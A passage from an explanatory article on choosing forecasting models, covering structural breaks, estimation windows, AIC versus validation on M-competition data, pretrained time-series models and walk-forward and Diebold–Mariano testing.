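Discarding useful data adds a loss of at most 0.04 here, compared with 0.60 for keeping the old data after a shift of one standard deviation. This is why a short window can be worth using after a large shift. The Ontario COVID-19 forecasts may be an example, since they improved when Zou and colleagues used only data from March 2022 onwards.

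Pesaran and Timmermann extend the trade-off to regressions with several predictors that are independent of the errors. Adding observations from before the break always increases the squared bias, but it reduces the variance of the forecast if the old data were no noisier than the new. The best window therefore includes more old data when the break is small, when few observations follow it, or when the noise increased at the break. If the break only increased the noise, the forecaster should use the whole sample to estimate the coefficients, but not the current size of the errors.

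Autoregressions are more complicated because their predictors depend on past errors. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003) found in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* that the best estimation window depends on which parameter changed, in which direction, and by how much. Short samples give biased estimates of autoregressive coefficients. Including data from before the break can reduce this bias, even when the break is large, if the series became less persistent.

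### When the break date is unknown

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the break date, which makes discarding old data riskier. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, calculated how large a break must be before a forecast from the estimated post-break sample beats one from the full sample. The table converts their large-sample results to the example of a mean with 100 observations.

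| Share of the sample before the break | Minimum shift if the date is known | Minimum shift if the date is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An early break has to be much larger than a later one to justify estimating its date, because dropping the few observations before it gains little and a badly estimated date can mean discarding many good ones.

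A forecaster should therefore require stronger evidence of a break than an ordinary test does. An ordinary test looks for a change of any size. When the break date is known and one coefficient is tested, it rejects stability at the 5% level if the squared t-ratio exceeds 3.84. Boot and Pick test whether the break is large enough to matter for the forecast, which raises the threshold to 7.00. When the date is unknown, their threshold is higher still, about 12.5 for a break after 80% of the sample.

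A walk-forward test can choose the estimation window without estimating a break date. The forecaster tries many starting dates for the estimation sample and keeps the one with the lowest MSFE over a recent test period. Pesaran and Timmermann compared this method with several others in eight situations, running 5,000 simulations of each. Their samples had 100 to 200 observations, with the last quarter reserved for the test. They also tried pooling, which averages the forecasts from all the windows with equal weights.

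With no break, the expanding window forecast best, but pooling or choosing a window by its test errors gave forecasts only 2% or 3% worse. Pooling did particularly well after a small change in a predictor's coefficient. After a large change, estimating the break date first was better because the break was easier to find. But the estimates were still poor for late breaks. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 62. Calculating the ideal amount of old data to keep generally gave slightly worse forecasts than discarding everything before the estimated break, because the calculation relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size.

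Very recent breaks are even harder to detect. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, note that standard tests usually exclude the last 5% to 15% of the sample from the search. They checked for a break each time new data arrived and, once they detected one, gradually shifted weight to a model estimated only on data from after the break. This brought only small improvements across many UK and US economic series. They prefer methods that need no break date. In some cases, averaging over estimation windows was the best of these, with little loss when there was no break.

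### Forecasts that adapt after a shift

Changing the model can also protect a forecast against structural breaks. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued that these breaks, especially shifts in means, are the main source of forecast failure. Castle, Clements and Hendry add that other suspected causes, such as a misspecified model, are relatively harmless when there are no breaks.

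After the mean of a series shifts, a stationary model's forecasts still revert to the old mean. Suppose a series is noise with variance 1 around a mean that has just risen by d. Forecasting with the old mean gives an MSFE of 1 + d². The naive forecast, also called the random walk forecast, is unbiased because the last value includes the shift. But it carries the last value's noise into the forecast, so its MSFE is 2. The naive forecast is therefore more accurate if the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the noise.

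Using a random walk to protect against a shift in the mean loses less accuracy when the series is persistent. If the series follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8 and an error variance of 1, the random walk has an MSFE of 1.11 when there is no shift, compared with 1.00 for the correct model. Once the mean has shifted by d and the series has settled around its new level, the old model has an MSFE of 1 + 0.04d². The random walk is again better when the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the series, which is now 1.67.

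Before the shift, AIC would probably select the AR(1) over the random walk. With 100 observations, the AR(1)'s AIC is expected to be lower by 100 ln(1.11) − 4, or about 6.5 points, where the 4 is the penalty for its constant and autoregressive coefficient. A walk-forward test on those observations would also favour the AR(1), since neither method can measure how well a model handles a break that has not happened yet.

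Differencing twice protects against a change in the growth rate. The double-differenced forecast projects the latest growth forward by adding the latest change to the last value. It is even noisier than the random walk forecast. For a series of pure noise around a constant mean, the double-differenced forecast has an MSFE of 6, compared with 2 for the random walk and 1 for the mean.

In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (2018, final version 2021), Castle, Doornik and Hendry measured these drawbacks and benefits in simulations with 100 observations. The series they forecast depends on its own last value and some of 15 predictors, whose future values the forecaster must also predict. The next table shows the MSFE when eight predictors matter and all eight shift by four standard deviations. The forecaster selects predictors at the 16% significance level, which is close to selecting by AIC.

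| Timing of the shift | Predictors forecast by their past mean | Predictors forecast by the last value plus the latest change | Average of several forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| In the period being forecast | 17.5 | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| One period earlier | 41.3 | 3.5 | 16.5 |

The adaptive forecast reduces the MSFE by more than 90% once the shift has appeared in the data. It is slightly worse if the shift is still to come, and about 40% worse if there is no shift. Forecasts based on the past mean have the largest errors in the last row because the predictors take several periods to reach their new level.

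The average in the last column combines forecasts from the selected model, a random walk for the predictors and a simple autoregression. It did best overall across the simulations, but after a large shift it was nearly five times worse than the adaptive forecast. Averaging therefore gives only partial protection when most of the combined forecasts rely on the old mean.

### Why loose selection can survive a break

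Castle and colleagues also asked whether breaks should make a forecaster stricter about including predictors. In a stable process, a predictor is worth including if its true coefficient is more than one standard error from zero, a rule that AIC's 16% test approximates. They found that the same cut-off applies when a predictor's mean shifts, as long as the forecaster either knows the predictor's future value or captures the shift with a random walk forecast after it has happened.

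A shift in a predictor does not change its relationship with the series. If unemployment jumps but still has the same effect on inflation, a model that includes unemployment will account for the jump. Dropping a relevant predictor therefore harms forecasts more after such a shift. If nobody foresaw the shift, the error it causes is so large that the choice of predictors hardly matters.

The 2018 working paper concludes that its results confirm AIC's optimality for forecasting outside the settings in which Akaike derived it, but those results concern only breaks in the predictors. They don't cover the 80/20 example, where a break in a coefficient led AIC to choose the worse model.

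Loose selection can also make forecasts worse when irrelevant predictors shift. Castle and colleagues first assumed that the forecaster knew the predictors' future values. When the eight relevant predictors shifted, selection at the looser 16% level gave a lower MSFE (2.22) than selection at the 5% level (2.55). When the seven irrelevant predictors shifted instead, the MSFE was higher at the 16% level (1.70) than at the 5% level (1.55). A small coefficient on an irrelevant predictor adds little error while the predictor stays in its usual range, but it adds a large error when the predictor shifts far enough. Castle and colleagues recommend a level of 10% to 16% for forecasters who do not know what kind of process they face.

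Searching for the breaks themselves requires a much stricter rule. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, use step-indicator saturation, which considers a possible step in the mean at every date and keeps only the significant ones. In a stable series with 100 candidate steps, a 16% test would keep about 16 false steps on average. At the 0.1% level, which the earlier study used for its plot of UK unemployment, the average would be only 0.1.

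### How often breaks matter in economic data

Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US economic and financial series. They fitted autoregressions to rolling 120-month windows, looked for breaks in the constant, and made one-month-ahead forecasts from 1970 to 2015. With one lag, a standard test found a break in 21.9% of the windows, but their test found one large enough to matter for forecasting in only 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. They may have been lower because the extra lags absorbed shifts in the mean, as in the example of the noise series.

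In the windows where at least one test found a break, using their test instead of the standard one to decide when to discard old data lowered the MSFE by an average of 5.2% with one lag and 7.1% with six. This supports ignoring small breaks, but it does not show how much a forecaster would lose by ignoring all breaks, because the comparison was with a method that responds to too many. Breaks that mattered were also concentrated in certain periods. After the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, their test found about as many breaks as the standard test. Over the full sample period, it found hardly any in prices or the stock market.

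In *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015) compared models that allow for breaks with models that do not, including autoregressions on rolling and expanding windows. They used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011, and about three-quarters had at least one break. This share is much higher than Boot and Pick's figures, partly because each series covers five decades instead of ten years, and partly because a change in the size of the errors also counts as a break.

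The table shows how often one of the break models gave the best forecasts. Predictive likelihood is the density a model assigned to the actual outcome before it happened, so it scores the whole forecast distribution.

| Series and horizon | Best by root mean squared error | Best by predictive likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 85% | about 20% |
| Quarterly, 4 quarters | 80% | about 20% |
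| Monthly, 1 month | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 67% | 0% |

The two scores lead to opposite conclusions, but neither gives strong evidence for either type of model. The root mean squared errors of the best break model and the best alternative usually differed by less than 5%, and the average difference was not statistically significant for either score. Bauwens and colleagues also picked the best model of each type after seeing the results, which a forecaster cannot do. No single break model was consistently the best, and simple rolling windows had the best predictive likelihood for many series.

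The error variance changed more than any other parameter, falling in many series in the early 1980s. The autoregressive coefficients were more stable. A model estimated on old data can therefore give a reasonable central forecast but be badly wrong about its uncertainty. Squared errors would hardly reflect this problem, while AIC and predictive likelihood both depend on the assumed variance.

Short windows can also do badly soon after a break. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, used the US figures available at the time of each forecast, before later revisions. After the early-1980s break in inflation, forecast errors were 7.5% to 52.9% larger with the alternatives to an expanding window, which included rolling windows, giving more weight to recent data, and averaging over windows. The expanding window also did better for US output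 growth from late 2008 to early 2011, but by a smaller margin.

This seems to conflict with the example of a shifted mean, where old data make forecasts much worse after a large shift. The results probably differ because Hännikäinen forecasts with autoregressions, which use the latest value and so partly adapt to a new level even with old coefficients. A short window then adds estimation error without removing as much bias. Eklund and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Clark and McCracken in which fixed rolling windows consistently ranked among the worst methods and model averaging ranked among the best. Rolling windows did better in the comparison by Bauwens and colleagues, so forecasters should test the window with the model and loss function they will use.

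### Permanent breaks, recurring regimes and future breaks

The right response to a change also depends on whether it will last. In the 80/20 example, the test over the last 20 observations correctly dropped the predictor because the coefficient had fallen to zero permanently. Suppose instead that the series alternates between a regime with a coefficient of 0.5 and one with a coefficient of 0, and let q be the probability that the next observation comes from the first regime. Ignoring estimation error, the expected MSFE is

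1 + 0.01q + 0.16(1 − q) with the full-sample coefficient of 0.4

1 + 0.25q without the predictor

and the predictor is worth keeping if q is above 0.4.

This probability can change with the horizon. Suppose the regimes last 80 and 20 months on average, each with a constant chance of ending in any given month, and the series is now in the second. The probability of being in the first regime is only 5% next month, but it passes 40% 11 months ahead and eventually approaches 80%. If a similar predictor is available at each horizon, the forecaster should leave it out of next month's forecast but include it in next year's. A walk-forward test of only one-month forecasts would not reveal this difference.

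Bauwens and colleagues compared models that take both views of change. One draws the parameters of each new regime from a distribution based on all past regimes, so the 2000s could resemble the 1950s as easily as the 1990s. Another starts from the parameters of the latest regime and lets them drift at each break, so recent data matter most. Both were among the better break models on average, and neither was consistently more accurate than the other. When a sample contains only one or two changes, it provides little statistical evidence for choosing between these views. The forecaster must then rely on knowing what caused the change, because a new tax or a change in how an agency measures the series is likely to last and a recession is not.

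No method of weighting past observations can detect a break that occurs after the forecast origin. Pesaran and Timmermann's advice on windows assumes that no break occurs in the period being forecast. Some of the models in the Bauwens study instead estimate the probability of a new break and include it in the forecast distribution. This can widen the range of likely outcomes, but it cannot predict the date or direction of a change when the data contain no sign of it.

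## What large collections of real series show

Real series mix trends, seasonal patterns, outliers and breaks in proportions that no simulation reproduces exactly. Researchers have therefore used different methods to select models for thousands of real series and scored the forecasts on later data. Most of these tests use data from the M competitions, public forecasting contests led by Spyros Makridakis. On these data, selecting by AIC, BIC or past forecast accuracy usually gives average errors within a few percent of each other. The choice of candidate models and the decision to combine forecasts often affect accuracy more.

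### Information criteria against validation

In many of the tests, the candidates are exponential smoothing models. Each model updates a level with every observation and may include a trend, a seasonal pattern or both. A damped trend flattens out as the forecast horizon grows. The usual alternative to an information criterion is validation on the last part of the series. In its simplest form, this is a walk-forward test with a single forecast origin.

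In *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting* (2006), Billah, King, Snyder and Koehler compared validation, information criteria and always using the most general model. They tested these approaches on simulated series and part of the data from the M3 forecasting competition, and AIC performed best. In *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) point out that the differences were small and validation had few forecasts to average. Snyder and Ord (2009) also report that AIC works only slightly better than validation on average.

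Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos (2016) made the comparison on all 3,003 M3 series in *Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria*. They forecast 6 years ahead for yearly series, 8 quarters for quarterly series, 18 months for monthly series and 8 periods for the rest. The table gives their percentage errors.

| Series | Number | AIC, mean | BIC, mean | Validation, mean | AIC, median | BIC, median | Validation, median |
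|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 18.86 | 17.86 | 17.85 | 9.68 | 9.36 | 9.53 |
| Quarterly | 756 | 9.89 | 9.77 | 9.95 | 4.57 | 4.75 | 4.39 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 14.38 | 14.29 | 14.79 | 6.78 | 6.86 | 6.95 |
| Other | 174 | 4.28 | 4.37 | 4.56 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

No method is consistently the most accurate. For quarterly series, validation has the highest mean error but the lowest median error, so a few badly forecast series can change which method looks best. AIC does clearly worse only on the yearly series, which have at most 41 observations, and AICc might have reduced the gap.

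On the monthly series, AIC and BIC selected different exponential smoothing models 43% of the time and different ARIMA models 61% of the time. But the mean monthly errors under the two criteria differed by only 0.09 percentage points, which suggests that the competing models often gave similar forecasts.

A much larger test gives the same impression. Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis (2021), in *Model combinations through revised base-rates*, used 95,434 series from the first, third and fourth M competitions. They chose among 6 exponential smoothing models for yearly data and 15 for quarterly and monthly data, and forecast 6 years, 8 quarters or 12 months ahead. For validation, they compared the models' absolute errors over one earlier period of the same length. They used BIC as the information criterion but report that AIC and AICc led to similar conclusions.

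They scored the forecasts by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), where lower is better. MASE is a model's average absolute forecast error divided by the average in-sample error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all series | 3.512 | 1.192 | 0.988 |
| Selection by BIC | 3.412 | 1.166 | 0.949 |
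| Selection by validation | 3.358 | 1.179 | 0.942 |
| Equal-weight average of all models | 3.231 | 1.174 | 0.948 |
| Average weighted by BIC | 3.351 | 1.152 | 0.942 |
| Average weighted by results on other series | 3.247 | 1.147 | 0.916 |

Validation was 1.6% better than BIC on yearly series, 1.1% worse on quarterly series and 0.7% better on monthly series. BIC had a clearer advantage in 95% prediction intervals. On a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes, validation was 17% worse on yearly series, 7% worse on quarterly series and 6% worse on monthly series. This is probably because validation compared models only on the size of their errors, while BIC uses a likelihood that also depends on the assumed variance. A forecaster who needs intervals should therefore validate both the intervals and the central forecast.

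### Fit, past accuracy and the forecast horizon

Fildes and Petropoulos review two studies, from 1989 and 1990, that found little or no relation between how well a method fits a series and how well it then forecasts. In *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* (1989), Robert Fildes proposed distinguishing aggregate selection, which applies one method to every series, from individual selection, which chooses a method for each series separately.

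Fildes and Petropoulos tested when choosing a method separately for each series is worth the effort, using 998 monthly M3 series of 126 observations. Their 12 candidates included naive forecasts, several kinds of exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and Theta. Theta, which was the most accurate method for monthly data in M3, is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus half the trend of the series. They made the first forecasts from observation 48 and used the errors up to observation 90 to make the first choice of method. For the final test, they scored forecasts 1 to 18 months ahead from the next 19 origins, updating the choice at each one.

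They repeated this for every possible list of 2 to 12 methods. For the lists whose methods had errors that were not highly correlated, the table shows how often individual selection had a lower error than aggregate selection, measured by the median across series of the mean absolute percentage error.

| How the method was chosen for each series | 2–4 methods | 5–8 methods | 9–12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
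| Lowest squared error in sample | 28% | 21% | 6% |
| Lowest past error one month ahead | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| Lowest past error at the horizon being forecast | 48% | 55% | 45% |
| Lowest past error averaged over all 18 horizons | 88% | 96% | 100% |

Choosing by in-sample fit did worst, and it did worse as the list of candidates grew, as the winner's curse would predict. This does not test AIC, because the in-sample rule had no penalty for parameters and minimised squared errors, while the final score used percentage errors. The result shows that relying on raw fit is dangerous, but leaves open whether penalising parameters or comparing past forecasts is the better remedy.

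Averaging errors over all horizons worked better than matching the horizon of the test to the horizon of the forecast, probably because it uses more data. At observation 90, a forecaster had 42 past errors one month ahead and 25 errors 18 months ahead, but 603 errors across all 18 horizons. Those errors overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 603 independent ones, but their average is still less noisy than the average at a single horizon. For seasonal series, however, matching the horizon gave the lowest error, by a narrow margin. A forecaster who needs 12-month forecasts can therefore reasonably consider errors at nearby horizons too, especially if the record is short.

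The percentages in the table are shares of lists of methods, many of which overlap, and do not measure the size of the gain. Over all 998 series, the typical error was 7.2% with individual selection, 7.4% with aggregate selection and 7.6% with an equal-weight average. Choosing the best method for each series in hindsight would have reduced it to 5.3%. Individual selection therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over aggregate selection. Much of the rest cannot be achieved, because the method that does best on one test period does so partly by luck.

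Individual selection helped most when the differences between candidates persisted. On seasonal series, where some of the 12 methods ignored the seasonal pattern, it lowered the error from 9.2% to 9.0%. It raised the error from 4.3% to 4.6% on non-seasonal series, where the better methods were hard to tell apart.

Fildes and Petropoulos also applied their rules to 251 product series from a British maker of household and personal care goods. Each series had only 40 months of data, and they forecast three months ahead. Individual selection again beat aggregate selection, with an error of 29.3% compared with 31.4%, but this time an equal-weight average of the methods beat both, at 27.8%. With only 12 or 13 past origins to compare, choosing one method per product was riskier than averaging the methods.

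### Learning from other series

A company with thousands of products can use data from all of them to decide how heavily its selection rule should penalize extra parameters. *Empirical Information Criteria for Time Series Forecasting Model Selection* (Billah, Hyndman and Koehler, 2003) keeps the form of AIC but estimates the penalty from forecasting results. The penalty for each series is chosen using the other series. A retailer interested in six-month forecasts could try several penalties on past data and keep the one that selected the models with the best six-month forecasts.

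On the M3 data, this empirical criterion beat both AIC and BIC, especially at longer horizons, where AIC's one-step penalty is least justified. The method combines the two approaches by using forecast errors to set the penalty and then the full sample of each series to choose its model. It needs many similar series, but Billah and colleagues also describe a version for a single series that generates artificial ones by bootstrapping.

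Petropoulos and colleagues recorded which model BIC selected for each series and which one then forecast best. For yearly data, BIC and validation each picked the best of the six models only 23% of the time. A random choice would be right 17% of the time.

BIC selected a model with a damped trend for only 3.6% of the yearly series, though such a model forecast best for 26% of them. Damping adds a parameter and makes little difference one step ahead, so BIC rarely selects it, but it can make a large difference six years ahead. This also helps explain Gardner's remark, in *Exponential smoothing*, that a damped trend applied to every series is still difficult to beat.

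The record of past mistakes can supply weights for combining the models. BIC's most common choice was a model with an undamped trend and errors proportional to the level. After that choice, the best forecasts came from:

- the selected model in 24% of cases
- the same trend with errors of constant size in 31%
- a damped trend in 29%
- no trend in 16%

Petropoulos and colleagues used percentages like these, split further among the six individual models, as weights whenever BIC made that choice. The resulting averages (last row of the earlier MASE table) had lower errors than selection by BIC, by 5% on yearly series, 2% on quarterly series and 3% on monthly series.

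Using the same record to pick a single model brought little benefit. For yearly data, the model with an undamped trend and constant-size errors was most often the best, at 29%. Using it for every series would have picked the best model more often than BIC did, but its average error was higher, with a MASE of 3.512 against 3.412 for BIC. An undamped trend forecasts very well when growth continues, but its errors are very large when growth stops, and these can outweigh its frequent successes in the average.

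Methods that learn across series also did well in the fourth competition, M4. The runner-up, FFORMA, combines forecasts using weights based on measurable features of each series. On a sample of 1,000 long monthly series, FFORMA's MASE was 0.889, compared with 0.939 for automatic ARIMA and 0.966 for automatic exponential smoothing.

### Shorter lists of candidates

According to Lemke and Gabrys (2008), the organisers of M3 found that complex models do not necessarily outperform simple ones. *Wielding Occam's razor* examines whether the same is true of longer and shorter lists of candidate models. Petropoulos and colleagues used AICc to choose from lists of different lengths for 50,045 monthly series from the M competitions, and forecast 18 months ahead from a single origin.

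| Candidates | Number of models | MASE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable exponential smoothing models | 19 | 1.046 | 1.3 |
| Without multiplicative trends | 15 | 0.947 | 0.8 |
| Reduced list | 8 | 0.942 | 0.4 |
| ARIMA, at most 2 terms | 15 | 0.938 | 0.1 |
| ARIMA, at most 4 terms | 70 | 0.931 | 4.3 |
| ARIMA, at most 8 terms | 495 | 0.941 | 255.3 |

Most of the improvement in exponential smoothing came from removing four models with multiplicative trends, in which the level grows by a constant percentage. At 5% a month, the level would multiply by 2.4 over 18 months. One month ahead, such a model forecasts much like one with a straight-line trend, so a one-step criterion such as AICc can select it because of a tiny difference in fit. A walk-forward test at 18 months could detect the problem, but excluding models with implausible long forecasts takes less work. The reduced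 list also omitted undamped trends and some combinations of error and seasonal pattern.

For ARIMA, accuracy improved as the limit on autoregressive and moving average terms rose to four, then declined by about 1% at higher limits. Searching with a limit of eight terms took 60 times as long as searching with a limit of four. A limit of two terms gave the best prediction intervals. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that information criteria may not penalise overfitting enough in the largest models.

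They also trained LightGBM, the tree-based method, on all the series together. Its MASE of 0.921 was 1.1% below that of the best ARIMA list and 2.2% below that of the reduced exponential smoothing list. The ranking reversed on 28,298 daily sales series for individual products in Walmart stores, with forecasts up to 28 days ahead from 13 origins. The score here was a scaled root mean squared error, because many days had no sales. This error was 0.713 for six exponential smoothing models chosen by AICc, 0.714 for a list of four, and 0.717 for an average of LightGBM models. At this level of detail, most of the variation is noise, so there is little additional pattern for a more flexible model to capture.

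### Weighting models by AIC instead of choosing one

Kolassa (2011), in *Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights*, compared selecting a single exponential smoothing model with averaging several, using series from the first and third M competitions. Averages weighted by AIC, AICc or BIC beat the models that the criteria selected, both in the accuracy of the central forecast and in how often the prediction intervals contained the outcome. Neither weighted nor simple averages were consistently better, and simple averages sometimes did worse than a single selected model.

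Barrow and colleagues report mean percentage errors for the M3 series that show where each approach works. For the last column, they ranked the forecasts by an information criterion, kept only those before the first unusually large gap in its values, and averaged them with equal weights.

| Series | Selected by AIC | Akaike weights | Equal weights, all models | Equal weights, shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
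| Yearly | 18.86 | 17.59 | 16.65 | 16.86 |
| Quarterly | 9.89 | 9.59 | 9.64 | 9.42 |
| Monthly | 14.38 | 14.06 | 15.20 | 14.13 |
| Other | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.38 | 4.29 |

Equal weights did best on yearly series and worst on monthly ones. A short yearly series gives little evidence for preferring one model, so weights estimated from it are mostly noise. A longer monthly series can show that some candidates are clearly unsuitable, such as a non-seasonal model for a strongly seasonal product, but an equal-weight average still includes them. The shortlist was close to the best method in every row because it removes the poor models without ranking the good ones precisely. In his retail data, Zanotti found that averaging just two or three models often gave nearly the best accuracy.

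### Pretrained models and the length of the series

Since 2023, forecasters have also been able to use large neural networks pretrained on many series, which can forecast a new series without estimating any parameters on it. The 2026 review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* reports results for three of these models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. All three had a lower total error across the forecast distribution than every statistical method listed.

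Such benchmarks can overstate the accuracy of the pretrained models, which may have seen the test data during training. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate these models had never appeared in any model's training data. They compared several of the models, including TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing, both selected by AICc.

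One of their tests used 1,000 monthly M4 series and a horizon of 18 months. They gave each method the full history, with a median of 281 observations, or only the latest part of it. The table shows the MASE.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
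| Average of Theta and the two above | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex, another pretrained model | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |

With two years of data, TimesFM-3 had an 11% lower error than automatic ARIMA. With the full history, the gap was 1%, and a simple average of three classical methods matched TimesFM-3. The M4 data may have been in some models' training sets, so these figures are more likely to overstate the pretrained models' advantage than understate it.

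AICc is part of the reason automatic exponential smoothing performs poorly with two years of monthly data. A seasonal model without a trend has about 15 parameters, counting the starting level and seasonal pattern, while a non-seasonal one has 3. With 24 observations, the AICc penalty is 90 for the seasonal model and about 7 for the non-seasonal one. The seasonal model is chosen only if it reduces the residual sum of squares by about 97% relative to the non-seasonal model. With 48 observations, a reduction of about 55% is enough.

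Ebrahim and colleagues showed the consequence by simulating 200 series of 24 months from a seasonal exponential smoothing process. The automatic procedure did not choose a seasonal model for any of them, and its average error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, which needs only the length of the seasonal cycle. Snyder and Ord ask whether starting values should count in AIC's penalty at all. If they did not, a cut of about 10% would be enough here, so the answer can determine whether a short series gets a seasonal forecast. Including the seasonal naive forecast in a small validation test avoids the need to settle this question.

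Searching for ARIMA orders itself makes forecasts of short series less accurate. On simulated non-seasonal series of 24 observations, automatic ARIMA's errors were 10% to 14% higher than those of an ARIMA model with the true orders and estimated coefficients. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that order selection causes much of the automatic method's disadvantage at this length.

Their last test used real data from after most of the models' training. They forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 240 months. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the classical average both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The differences among these methods were not statistically significant, and a few series had a large influence. TimesFM-3 projected some recent movements much too far, including the 2024 fall in short-term interest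 rates, but its median MASE of 0.426 was close to ARIMA's 0.411.

AICc-selected models therefore remain competitive on long monthly series and are worth including in any test of a pretrained model. With two years of data or less, a pretrained model or a simple seasonal rule is a more promising starting point.

### From thousands of series to one

A difference in accuracy that is clear across a large collection may hardly matter for a single series. Suppose method A's MASE is 0.01 lower than method B's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.30 across series. Over 10,000 independent series, the standard error of the average difference is 0.003, so A's lead is clear. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A will be more accurate on only 51% of the series.

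Ebrahim and colleagues averaged errors over up to three forecast origins for each of their M4 series. The mean MASE was 0.914 for TimesFM-3 and 0.923 for automatic ARIMA, and TimesFM-3 was the more accurate of the two on 52.6% of the series. Theta's mean error was 6% higher than TimesFM-3's, but Theta was more accurate than TimesFM-3 on 43% of the series.

The features of a series may not reveal which group it belongs to. Ebrahim and colleagues measured four features of each M4 series, including the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern, and found the ten simulated series most like it. They then used the relative accuracy of TimesFM-3 and ARIMA on those ten to predict the two models' relative accuracy on the M4 series. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the outcomes and were no better than making the same prediction for every series.

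Average results can still help forecasters choose candidates and a sensible default. Fildes and Petropoulos (2014) argue in *Is there a Golden Rule?* that a rule that suits the average situation should not apply automatically to every series, because no extrapolation method can handle every forecasting problem.

Past forecasts of a series may show whether selecting a method for it is worthwhile. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) ranked the 12 methods at each origin and measured how closely those rankings agreed with the overall ranking for the same series. The median correlation was 0.45, ranging from 0.01 to 0.91. On the quarter of series with the most stable rankings, individual selection had an error of 5.4%, compared with 5.9% for an equal-weight average. On the rest, both had an error of 8.3%. A forecaster therefore has little to gain from selecting one method instead of averaging several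 if the leading method changes from one origin to the next.

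## How far a walk-forward check can be trusted

Stable rankings are a good reason to select one model, but walk-forward results can still be misleading. A model selected by AIC may do badly because it is a poor model or because the test included a few unlucky months. It may also do well because data from the test period influenced its selection.

### Rerunning AIC at every origin

One way to check AIC is to test the whole selection procedure. At each origin, the forecaster computes every candidate's AIC from the data available at that date, forecasts with the model that has the lowest value, and records the error. The selected model can change from one origin to the next.

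In the 84-month example, AIC's choice of model would probably change during the test. Model A's −2ℓ is 9 lower than model B's on the full sample, and its three extra parameters add 6 to its AIC. If the advantage of 9 had built up evenly, it would have been 9 × 60/84 = 6.4 at month 60, putting A's AIC only 0.4 below B's. A little noise could then make B's AIC the lower one, so the test would mix forecasts from both models.

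The MSFE of these forecasts estimates how well selection by AIC works on this series. The forecaster can compare it with the MSFE of selection by BIC, an average of the candidates or the naive forecast. If selection by AIC has a clearly higher MSFE than the naive forecast, the forecaster should rethink the list of candidates or the selection rule. But if AIC selected the current model only at the last few origins, the MSFE is weak evidence of how well that model forecasts.

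### Testing one fixed model

The alternative is to keep one model throughout the test and re-estimate only its coefficients at each origin. This is a fair test if the forecaster chose the model using only data from before the test period, for example by computing AIC on the first 60 months. If the forecaster chose the lag order using all 84 months, data from the test period influenced the choice of model, even though every set of coefficients uses only past data.

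Hansen and Timmermann's Wald-statistic formula for nested models gives an idea of the size of the leak. Suppose there are 100 observations, two extra lags have true coefficients of zero, and the test covers the second half of the sample. Let T be the smaller model's total squared forecast error minus the larger model's, divided by the error variance. Over all samples, the Wald statistics for the full sample and for its first half both average 2, so T averages

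2 − 2 + 2 ln(0.5) = −1.4

and the useless lags make the forecasts worse, as they should.

But AIC selects these lags only when the full-sample statistic exceeds 4. In those samples, it averages 6, the first-half statistic averages 4, and T averages

6 − 4 − 1.4 = +0.6

The useless lags now seem to lower the MSFE by about 1.2%, but they will raise the MSFE of forecasts made after the end of the sample by about 6%, because their estimated coefficients are unusually far from zero.

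This leak gives the model an unfair advantage in the test, so a good score is weak evidence for the model, while a bad score is stronger evidence against it.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test measures whether the gap between two sets of forecasts is large relative to its sampling error. With squared error as the loss, the forecaster subtracts one model's squared error from the other's for each forecast. If d̄ is the average difference, V is its estimated variance per forecast and P is the number of forecasts, the statistic is

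DM = d̄ / √(V/P)

In the usual case, the test statistic has an approximately standard normal distribution if the forecasts are equally accurate, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the 84-month example, A's squared error is 0.25 higher than B's on average. If the monthly differences had a standard deviation of 1.0, the statistic would be

0.25 / (1.0/√24) = 1.2

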